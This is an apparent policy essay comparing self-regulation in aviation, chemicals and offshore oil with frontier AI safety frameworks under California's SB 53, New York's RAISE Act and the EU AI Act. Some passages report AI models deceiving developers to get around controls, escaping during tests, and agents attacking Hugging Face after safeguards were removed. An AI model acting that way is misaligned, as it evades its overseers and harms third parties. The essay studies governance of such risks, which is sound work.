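The most detailed criticism came from the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives, in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to a fault in MCAS within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than ten and considered the result catastrophic. Several of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the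 representatives who answered said they had perceived undue pressure.

An international panel of aviation authorities reached similar conclusions in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). It found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's representatives. It also found that Boeing had not presented MCAS to the FAA as a complete system, and that too few FAA specialists were closely involved to notice.

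Delegation wasn't the only cause. Indonesian investigators also blamed poor maintenance and the crew's handling of the emergency, and the House committee criticised FAA managers who had overruled their own engineers and sided with Boeing. In January 2020, a committee appointed by the transportation secretary defended delegation as part of an effective system. Manufacturers' employees had approved work on many safe aircraft, though those aircraft mostly used familiar technology. At Boeing, the arrangement failed on a new feature that the FAA didn't properly understand.

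Congress kept delegation but increased the FAA's role when it passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The FAA now has to approve each person who acts for it at a large manufacturer, and those people can talk to FAA staff directly. A supervisor who interferes with their work can face a fine. The FAA also can't delegate decisions about certain critical new features until it has checked the company's assumptions about how pilots will react.

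An expert panel set up under the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reforms had made retaliation against its representatives harder but still possible. In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for 787s. The agency renewed Boeing's wider authorisation for three years from June 2025. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of the final certificates again, with the company and the agency taking alternate weeks.

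### Would the same methods work for AI?

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws eight lessons for AI from aviation and nuclear power. It concludes that voluntary safety initiatives can play an important part in governing frontier AI because they use companies' expertise and resources without overburdening those companies. The paper makes five recommendations to industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum and two to national regulators.

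Nuclear power and aviation were chosen as cases in which industry bodies had been key to improving safety. Studying them is a good way to learn how an industry body can succeed, but it doesn't tell us how often one does. Both industries also had a regulator that could stop a company from operating. A frontier AI developer in the United States doesn't need a federal licence, so no agency can suspend one if the developer ignores its peers.

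*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 works, describes researchers studying the NRC and the FAA as possible models for an AI regulator. How well the comparison works depends on which part of the nuclear and aviation arrangements one wants to copy.

There are fewer frontier AI developers than there were companies in INPO, which should make it easier for them to monitor one another. But AI developers compete directly, whereas in 1979 a nuclear company mostly sold electricity in its own area at regulated prices and could lend an engineer to another company without losing customers. If six AI developers formed a similar body, every inspector borrowed to review a developer would come from one of its rivals and might spend weeks around its secrets. INPO could also share lessons from 66 sites without naming the plant involved, but in a group of six, most people would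 guess which developer it was.

AI developers share a reputation to some extent, but one developer's failure may not threaten the others as much as one nuclear company's failure threatened its peers. Taylor and Wolak argue that nuclear companies police one another because a country can close all its reactors and get electricity from other sources. Banks have less reason to do this, since governments consider the financial sector essential and will rescue it after a disaster. If governments come to see AI as essential too, a careful developer will have less to fear from a careless one. Trout thinks a disaster could lead to either a rescue or a regulatory backlash, and that each becomes less likely as the other becomes more likely.

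AI accidents are also harder to learn from. Plane crashes are usually public, and independent investigators examine the wreckage. If a model helps someone plan an attack, investigators may never find out, and if a model escapes during a test, the developer may be the only one to know. This makes confidential reporting more valuable for AI than for aviation. NASA's role suggests that employees could report to a body with no power to punish them or their company. The Frontier Model Forum warns that confusing its members' information-sharing with other kinds of reporting could damage cooperation. Aviation has kept its confidential reports separate from the FAA's enforcement for the same reason.

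INPO's inspectors could also rely on settled knowledge of what a well-run plant looks like, and they needed no new theory to recognize sleeping operators as a problem. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out that people disagree much more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about what makes an aircraft airworthy. The 737 MAX shows how dangerous delegation can be when the engineering isn't settled. If Congress applied its 2020 rule on critical new features to AI, an agency could delegate very little about a frontier model, because so much of it is new.

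An inspection every two years would miss several generations of AI models. But INPO mainly inspected how a company was run, including staff training, how it dealt with known faults and whether employees could report problems. These things change more slowly than models do, so an AI inspector could check them every few months and leave the testing of each new model to specialists.

AI also differs from nuclear power in facing foreign competition. A reactor in China can't take customers from one in Ohio, so American nuclear companies could agree to higher standards without losing business abroad. They also had reason to help foreign operators improve, and after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 the industry founded a world association to do so. Aviation is closer to AI, since the House committee found that Boeing was under great pressure to compete with Airbus, its European rival, when it developed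 the 737 MAX. But Airbus still needed the FAA's approval to sell to American airlines, so Boeing could not argue that it alone would have to obey strict rules. An American AI developer can make that argument when its competitor is a foreign model that anyone can download.

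## What happens when a safety body also lobbies? Chemicals and offshore oil

American nuclear companies use separate organisations for safety inspection and lobbying, but chemical and oil companies gave both jobs to their main trade associations. The chemical industry's safety programme seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution. In offshore oil, the trade association wrote a voluntary safety standard, then spent years resisting efforts to make such standards compulsory. Those efforts succeeded only after a disaster.

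### What chemical companies promised

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful company could do little on its own to restore its reputation.

The industry responded with Responsible Care, a programme that began in Canada in 1985. The main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted it in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow ten principles and six codes, which covered pollution, plant safety, workers' health, transport, the safe use of products, and dealings with neighbours.

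The codes listed over 100 practices but set no targets. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel persistent offenders but had never expelled a company for breaking the codes, partly because competition law limits how far companies can punish one another.

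### Did members pollute less?

Companies chose whether to join Responsible Care, so simply comparing members' pollution with non-members' would be misleading. King and Lenox found that companies with dirtier plants than others in the same line of business were more likely to be members when the programme began.

King and Lenox therefore looked at how fast companies improved. They studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic releases that the companies reported to the government. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals and compared each plant with others of similar size that made similar products.

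Members improved more slowly than non-members in the main analysis. A second analysis, which allowed for lasting differences between companies, found no significant effect, but it could easily have missed a real one because it depended on the few companies that joined or left during the study.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and the cuts came faster after 1990. Members kept improving at roughly their old pace, so the faster progress came from companies outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn critics' attention to those companies, in which case it did some good, though not by changing its own members.

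Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt more directly with the problem that companies chose whether to join. They studied 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. One of their methods used the circumstances of a company's other plants. For example, if local politicians press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow has more reason to join Responsible Care. If it joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. Plants that became members because of events elsewhere make a fairer comparison with non-members.

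On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Plants in the study were cutting their pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of reductions.

The method assumes that Dow learns nothing in New Jersey that helps it pollute less in Louisiana. The size of the effect is also uncertain. An earlier version of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found that air pollution relative to plant size rose by 7–9%, and only in some models. Both versions find that members did not clean up faster than comparable companies.

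### Why did accidents fall?

The same two economists found a much better result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants belonging to 1,867 companies over the same years. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%.

In the raw figures, member plants had more accidents than the others, with 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12, according to slides for a talk on the research, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* An accident counted if it killed at least one person or put three in hospital. The reduction in accidents appears only after adjusting for the fact that companies with more dangerous plants were more likely to join.

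To make that allowance, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used the Clean Air Act, which was forcing some companies to cut certain air pollutants anyway. These companies joined Responsible Care more often because promising to pollute less cost them little extra, but the law had no obvious effect on how many of their workers died in explosions. The comparison is clever, but its result was statistically significant only at the 10% level, where researchers usually want 5%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, they found that membership prevented 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter as many as in the first comparison. Responsible Care probably reduced accidents, but it is unclear by how much.

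The most likely reason for the difference is that companies had more to gain from preventing accidents. An accident can lead to lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and workers don't want to be hurt. Managers can also prevent many accidents just by paying more attention. Responsible Care encouraged them to do so, because chief executives had to sign the annual reports and faced pressure from their peers at regional meetings.

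Cutting toxic releases often required new equipment or a redesigned production process, and companies gained little from it because the law didn't restrict several of the chemicals. Peer pressure apparently got managers to take cheap steps that already served their companies' interests, but not expensive ones that mainly helped other people. A similar AI programme would probably achieve least when safety meant delaying a profitable launch.

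Responsible Care also seems to have helped the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one chemical company's accident did less harm to other chemical companies after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. Fewer accidents may explain some of this benefit, but members gained it without cleaning up faster than non-members. King and Lenox had warned that this could happen. A trade association can try to protect its members' reputation by influencing public opinion instead of improving their conduct, whereas a fishermen's union has to protect the fish because its members depend on them.

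### Outside certification

King concluded that good programmes rely on outside pressure and often on independent checks. His research with Lenox helped Responsible Care "achieve its promise", according to a federal report he cites in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. By 2002 the industry was defending the programme by saying that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every member needed certification from an outside body.

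Certification made little measurable difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' emissions with those of other chemical plants before and after the change. It used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no detectable effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period.

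These studies could have missed a small benefit, especially in preventing serious accidents, which are rare. But a certifier can confirm that a company has a system for managing pollution without requiring the company to buy equipment that reduces pollution. The outside audits in the White House accord, which has no penalties, could have the same weakness.

### How the oil lobby wrote the government's rules

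On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. About 5 million barrels of oil escaped from BP's well. In *Changing Business as Usual*, the national commission on the disaster blamed mistakes by BP and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean. It also blamed the way the industry set its safety standards.

The American Petroleum Institute (API) wrote most of those standards and was also the industry's main lobbyist. The commission concluded that lobbying had "compromised" API as a standard-setter, because API regularly resisted rules that would cost its members money. Industry officials told the commission that API's safety standards increasingly reflected a "lowest common denominator" that almost every company could easily meet, rather than the industry's best practice.

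The US Department of the Interior then relied on API's standards for its regulations, so weak industry standards led to weak regulations. When the Deepwater Horizon exploded, no meaningful federal rules covered testing the cement that seals a well, or the pressure test that shows whether the seal is holding. Halliburton's managers had let the cement job go ahead even though the cement had repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests.

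API replied on its website that the commission was judging a whole industry by "a single incident" (Van Ryan, 2011, *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements*). But the commission had other evidence. Dozens of companies had lost control of wells in the Gulf a total of 79 times between 1996 and 2009. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, even though many of the same companies operated in both.

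### A voluntary standard becomes law

In 1993 API published Recommended Practice 75, a voluntary standard for managing offshore safety. Each company would identify its own hazards and set up procedures to control them. Britain had begun to require something similar after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

From the early 2000s, the American offshore regulator tried to make such systems compulsory. API led the opposition and argued for keeping them voluntary. It would have struggled to call the idea unworkable, because many companies operating in the Gulf already used such systems in the North Sea and Canada. The government adopted the requirement in October 2010, six months after the explosion, and wrote API's own standard into the rule.

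API's standard survived regulation by becoming law, even though API had fought to keep such systems voluntary. API evidently objected more to making the standard mandatory than to its content. Because of that opposition, companies could legally ignore the standard for most of a decade. OpenAI likewise opposed SB 1047, although the bill largely repeated OpenAI's own promises.

### The Center for Offshore Safety

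The commission wanted the oil industry to set up a safety institute like the nuclear industry's, with rigorous inspections and strong backing from chief executives. It insisted that the institute be separate from API, which it called "culturally ill-suited to drive a safety revolution". It admitted that this would be harder than in nuclear power, because oil companies were more varied, had more technical secrets to protect and worried about breaking competition law.

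The commission was less critical of the chemical industry. It described Responsible Care as a useful precedent and credited peer pressure with the programme's success, although a trade association ran that programme too.

API set up its own body, the Center for Offshore Safety, in March 2011. 24/7 Wall St.'s *A New Oil Industry Safety Group Controlled By The Oil Industry* (2011) reports that API placed it in a separately funded arm that handles standards and certification, separate from its lobbyists. A year later Chad Deaton, an industry chief executive, complained that the Center had started well but "lost its teeth", according to Oil & Gas Journal's *COS names Williams as executive director*. A Center board member replied that the Center had deliberately kept quiet while it developed an auditing system.

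That system gave the Center an important role in enforcing the law. Companies must send the regulator audits of their safety systems, and the Center accredits the auditors. In Oil & Gas Journal's *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety*, the director said that essentially every audit had used the Center's tools and methods. The oil industry's main lobbying organisation wrote the standard behind the law and also approves the auditors who check whether companies follow it.

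Separate funding did not fully separate lobbying from standard-setting at API. Holly Hopkins, an API policy adviser, testified for the group before Congress in 2015. In her testimony, *Innovations in Safety Since the 2010 Macondo Incident*, she said she was also "extensively engaged" in developing API's standards.

### Has offshore drilling become safer?

The industry's own evidence is encouraging but limited. Green (2015) reported in *Making Offshore Operations Even Safer*, an article on API's website, that the Center's members had no deaths, no losses of well control and no large spills in the Gulf in 2013. The record covers only one year and only companies that had chosen to join, which may have been more careful to begin with.

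The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, have examined offshore safety twice since then. Their *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* (2016) repeated the commission's call for a safety body that does no lobbying. It suggested making the Center independent of API and requiring every company that works offshore to join.

Neither had happened when the Academies published *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023). The companies taking part in the Center accounted for about two-thirds of offshore production, while companies with over 90% of production were voluntarily sending safety data to SafeOCS, a neutral body that the regulator pays for. SafeOCS shows that a safety scheme can attract most of the industry without a trade association running it. The gap doesn't prove that companies distrust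 API, because sharing data with SafeOCS may cost them less than joining the Center.

The 2023 study found considerable improvement since 2010. It credited the compulsory safety systems, tighter rules on well control, better training, data sharing, and inspections focused on the riskiest operations. The data were too poor to measure the risk of another disaster, so these conclusions rest on the committee's judgement.

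The Gulf has had no blowout comparable to Deepwater Horizon since 2010, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Ten Years Into the Gulf Research Program*. But the Gulf had also gone about 30 years without a major spill before Deepwater Horizon, so the record since then is weaker evidence than it sounds.

The Academies' 2023 study also found large gaps. Companies differed greatly in their commitment to the compulsory systems. Contractors do at least 80% of the work offshore, but the regulator can impose the requirement only on leaseholders. American inspections last a day or less, whereas the North Sea approach would need several days. API had published a newer edition of its standard, but the regulations still used the old one. A law that copies an AI company's safety framework could go out of date in the same way, and much faster.

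### How much of this is due to lobbying?

The commission had good evidence that lobbying harmed API's standards, since people in the industry said so. But API also works by consensus, and members that have to agree on a standard may settle for a weak one even if nobody lobbies. Comparing these arrangements with INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, helps show how much lobbying matters.

| Arrangement | Does the same organisation lobby? | Penalties | Outside checks | Result |
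|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care at first | Yes | Expulsion, never used | None required | Pollution no better than elsewhere, but probably fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Yes | Expulsion | Compulsory certification | No detectable further change |
| API's standard, 1993–2010 | Yes | None | None required | Many more deaths than in European waters |
| API's standard as law, from 2010 | Yes | Government fines | Compulsory audits and short government inspections | Considerable but uneven improvement |
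| INPO | No | Higher insurance premiums, and the regulator can close a plant | Thorough inspections by INPO and the regulator | Large improvement, though INPO's share is unclear |

Lobbying can't explain all the differences in results. In chemicals, accidents fell but pollution didn't, under the same trade association, the American Chemistry Council. API still lobbied after 2010, when offshore safety improved. In both industries, results seem to have depended more on whether companies had a strong reason to act, either because accidents were expensive or the law required it.

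However, lobbying can be the reason that penalties and inspections are missing. API's campaign against compulsory safety systems kept its own standard unenforceable until 2010, so it makes little sense to ask whether the lobbying or the lack of enforcement did the damage. The chemical industry may have done something similar. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite Givel, a researcher who read the trade association's confidential documents and concluded that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to stave off regulation.

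The oil case therefore gives some support to critics of AI lobbying, more for their claim that lobbying weakens outside pressure than for their claim that a company's lobbying proves its safety work insincere. Responsible Care probably prevented some serious accidents, whatever its founders' motives were.

Three industries are too few to settle the question, and they differ in much more than lobbying. The nuclear industry had a stronger regulator, fewer companies to organise and less competition. None of the three shows what happens when a safety body stays out of lobbying but isn't backed by serious penalties, which appears to be the Frontier Model Forum's position. Staying out of lobbying spares the Forum the conflict of interest that the commission saw in API. But chemical companies lacked a reason to act when cutting pollution was expensive, and the Forum's staying out of lobbying doesn't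 give AI developers one.

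## What happens to AI safety frameworks once the law requires them?

Lawmakers have begun to give AI developers an outside reason to do safety work, which chemical companies lacked. California, New York and the European Union all require the largest developers to have a safety framework. The two states can penalise a company that breaks its framework, but they let the company decide what to promise and weaken its promises later. EU law is stricter because a company must reduce the most serious risks regardless of what it promised in its framework.

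### What the three laws require

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) covers developers that train a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Its main duties fall on large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing their approach to ten subjects, including what counts as a dangerous capability, which safeguards it calls for, and how the company protects its model weights. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of the risks they assessed. Smaller developers covered by the law have some duties too, but its penalties apply only to large ones.

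California's legislators turned a voluntary company practice into law. They wrote in the law's findings that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks, but that not all of them gave the public enough information.

New York at first went further. The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, would have required "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" and barred developers from releasing a model that created such a risk. Hochul thought the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and in March 2026 she signed the amendments she had negotiated.

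The new text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), contains neither requirement. A New York court will therefore compare a developer's conduct with the developer's own framework instead of asking whether the risk was reasonable. Hochul had a point, since companies would have had to guess what a court would consider unreasonable, but negligence law already holds drivers and doctors to similarly vague standards.

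New York kept some features that California lacks. A framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law at the developers' expense, and it can make rules that require more reporting. Large developers must also file an ownership statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. This requirement is closer to registration than to licensing, because the law doesn't let the office reject a complete statement on safety grounds.

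In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the potential for large-scale harm, to assess and reduce that risk. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) explains that developers that don't follow the Code of Practice must find another way to show that they comply. A company that follows the Code must define its risk levels by measurable capabilities. At least one level must be beyond what current models can do, so the company has to plan for it before a model reaches it.

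The AI Act also covers more models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold, according to DLA Piper (2025).

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models above 10^26 calculations with revenue over $500 million | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in the state | Developers of models above 10^25 calculations, or of smaller ones that officials designate |
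| Must publish | Framework, and a risk summary for each new model | The same | Framework, sometimes in shortened form |
| Breach | Not publishing, reporting or following the framework, or misleading the public about risks | The same | Not meeting the Act's duties |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Under the Code, two days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches |
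| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for some staff | None in the Act | Yes, in the Code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with the new office | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

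Both states considered requiring outside evaluations but dropped the idea. CSIS reports that an early version of the RAISE Act required them, and that California's legislators added such a requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. Illinois kept one in its own law, so it will be the first of the three states to test whether required outside evaluations work.

The state laws also face federal opposition. President Trump's task force can challenge them in court, but Zhang and colleagues note that overriding them would generally take an act of Congress.

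### Breaking, rewriting or blurring a promise

Suppose a developer that earns $20 billion a year has promised in its framework not to release a model above risk level 3 without a filter that blocks help with biological weapons. The developer finishes a level 4 model before the filter is ready, and a rival is about to release a similar one.

If the developer releases the model anyway, it violates the law in both states, even if the model never harms anyone. California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million, which this company earns every 26 minutes, and New York's could seek the same for a first violation. Falsely claiming in the release documents that the company had followed its framework would be a separate violation. California's SB 53 doesn't specify whether each day the model stays on the market counts as a new violation. Neither law provides for withdrawing the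 model.

In the EU, breaking the promise isn't automatically illegal, but the developer would have to show that it had reduced the risk in some other way. If it couldn't, the Commission could fine it up to $600 million and require it to restrict or withdraw the model.

The developer could also delete the promise before the release. Both states would then require it to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but neither sets a standard for the justification, so "Our competitors don't use such a filter" might be enough. The developer could apparently change its framework on 1 March, release the model on 2 March and publish the change on 31 March, although a court might hold it to the old version until then. In the EU, deleting the promise wouldn't remove the duty to reduce the risk, because that duty comes from the AI Act.

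A third option is to make the promise vague, as in "We will consider appropriate safeguards for high-risk models", which is almost impossible to break. California might accept this, since SB 53 only requires a company to describe how it "approaches" safeguards. New York requires more detail, so its officials would have better grounds to object. The wording would not satisfy the EU Code, because "high-risk" isn't a measurable capability.

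The developer may even keep the promise word for word and decide that the model is only level 3. Both states ban materially false statements about catastrophic risk but excuse those that were reasonable and made in good faith. Tests of dangerous capabilities are often uncertain enough for a company to defend the lower rating.

The state laws are therefore strongest against an open breach, which a company with good lawyers will seldom need to commit.

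### Incidents and whistleblowers

The states' incident-reporting rules are narrower than they sound. A "critical safety incident" generally has to involve death, injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The exception, which requires no such harm, is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Both states define a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

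A model that hacked another company and did $50 million of damage might therefore not count. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 might not count either, unless the way the models escaped qualifies as deception. The EU Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches applies even if no one is hurt.

Both states also require companies to submit confidential summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries could reveal problems before a model is released. The public will learn less from California's first incident report, which will combine the incidents and leave out the developers' names. That report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

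SB 53 gives strong protection to some employees who report a serious danger or a violation. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also set up an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report.

However, this whistleblower protection covers only staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, and only if they report to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone with the right authority inside the company. It doesn't cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR, which figured in OpenAI's dispute with three dismissed researchers. California's general whistleblower law still applies, but an employee who tells an evaluator something it needs to know may be taking a legal risk.

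### The first alleged breaches

In February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated as a high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards at that risk level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them.

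OpenAI said it was complying with the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said that a model needed the extra safeguards only if it also had long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI could have settled the question earlier, but it published this clarification in the safety report released with the model.

OpenAI also says it has no robust way to measure long-range autonomy, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the Midas Project's findings. The exception OpenAI relies on is therefore hard for anyone to check. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the original wording was clear.

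Good faith might not be a complete defence under SB 53, which excuses a misleading statement made reasonably and in good faith but has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. A court would still have to decide what OpenAI's framework meant. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against whoever wrote it, and if they treated frameworks the same way, companies would have a reason to write them clearly.

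The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. This may be normal for law enforcement, but it gives other developers no guidance on whether OpenAI's interpretation was acceptable.

Gallagher describes a similar dispute over Google. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When asked about risk evaluations, Google first pointed to those for Gemini 3 Pro and later said it had done additional ones. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the update, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think was already running on the new model.

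SB 53 requires a new risk summary for a "substantially modified" model, but each developer must explain in its own framework how it decides which modifications are substantial. A company can therefore influence when it has to produce a new summary.

California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it was testing while assuring the public that the tests were strictly controlled. It also alleges that hundreds of AI agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer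 hacking spree* that the state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations.

These claims are unproven. SB 53 could still matter to the case, because California's unfair-competition law also covers business practices that break other laws. But the older laws let the state ask a court to order changes at OpenAI, while SB 53's own penalty for violating a framework is a fine.

The case also shows that a company's safety promises can have legal consequences outside its framework. A company that tells the public its tests are safe may have to defend that statement under ordinary law. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that the Federal Trade Commission is also investigating OpenAI and other developers. According to Axios, the commission is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices.

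### Do enforceable promises become firmer or weaker?

Making safety promises legally enforceable could help safety staff hold companies to them, because a manager who wants to skip a safeguard would have to persuade the company's lawyers as well as its engineers. But it could also lead companies to promise less, to reduce their risk of being fined for breaking a promise.

The size of the fine affects whether a company makes firm promises. Suppose a firm promise earns a company trust worth $5 million, and the company has a 10% chance of breaking it. A $1 million fine adds an expected cost of only $100,000, so the company has little reason to change the promise. A $600 million fine would add $60 million, so a selfish company would drop the promise. Simply raising SB 53's penalties could therefore produce vaguer frameworks. The EU partly avoids this problem because companies must reduce the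 risk even if they drop the promise.

The best evidence that companies promise less once the law requires a framework comes from Anthropic. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher reports that the compliance framework defined risk levels but attached no binding safeguards to them, while the detailed commitments stayed in the voluntary policy.

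Anthropic may have had a good reason to keep its voluntary policy separate from the framework the law requires. A company that experiments with an ambitious policy will make mistakes, and it may be less ambitious if every mistake could lead to a fine. But the separation protects Anthropic less than it might seem to, because SB 53 bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. Anthropic could therefore break the law by falsely claiming to follow its voluntary policy.

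Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed the promise to pause from its voluntary policy. The timing fits the prediction that companies will promise less, but Anthropic gave other reasons. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", but he didn't think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. The threat of a fine would probably increase it.

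Other companies weakened or bent their rules before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025. In August xAI promised not to release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a certain test. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released a coding model that scored 71.9% and argued that the limit didn't apply to that kind of model. SB 53's penalties can't explain these decisions, because the companies made them before anyone knew whether the bill would pass.

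There is less evidence that the law has made companies' promises firmer. OpenAI adopted stricter rules on training and testing in November 2026, but it might have done so without SB 53, because it had just been through the Hugging Face attack, a pause and several investigations.

Comparing old and new frameworks shows which promises changed, but not why, or whether companies behaved differently. New York may provide a better test in 2027. If frameworks become more specific once the state's law requires detail, that would be some evidence that a law's wording can prevent vague promises. The evidence would be stronger if companies also kept their most demanding promises.

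### Federal control without a statute

In June 2026 the federal government took two models off the market without a frontier AI statute to rely on. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act provides for such a step.

The voluntary review that Trump ordered on 2 June concerns national security, and companies can legally decline it. O'Brien reports that the director of the National Security Agency leads the process of deciding which models qualify. The White House insisted that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models".

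Ten days later, an export-control directive barred non-citizens from access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, which can include giving them access inside the United States. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the directive as forcing Anthropic to withdraw both models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited its initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

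Lawfare argues that this amounts to licensing in practice, despite the June order's disclaimer. After seeing a competitor lose its best products for nearly three weeks, a developer would be reckless to release a powerful model without consulting officials first. OpenAI's decision suggests that the pressure wasn't limited to Anthropic, though other companies might have expected gentler treatment because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court.

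A licensing system usually has published criteria, so companies know what they have to do, along with a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Developers therefore face some of the burdens of licensing with few of its protections.

Such informal control also does little to encourage self-governance, because the government can use export controls against a company that has kept every promise in its framework. Officials could support good frameworks by publishing the safeguards they expect and leaving alone the developers that meet them.

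### Three proposals in Congress

Three proposals before Congress in early December 2026 would give the government statutory power to block dangerous models. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim and colleagues report that each would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations of frontier models. The proposals differ in how much they would leave to the companies.

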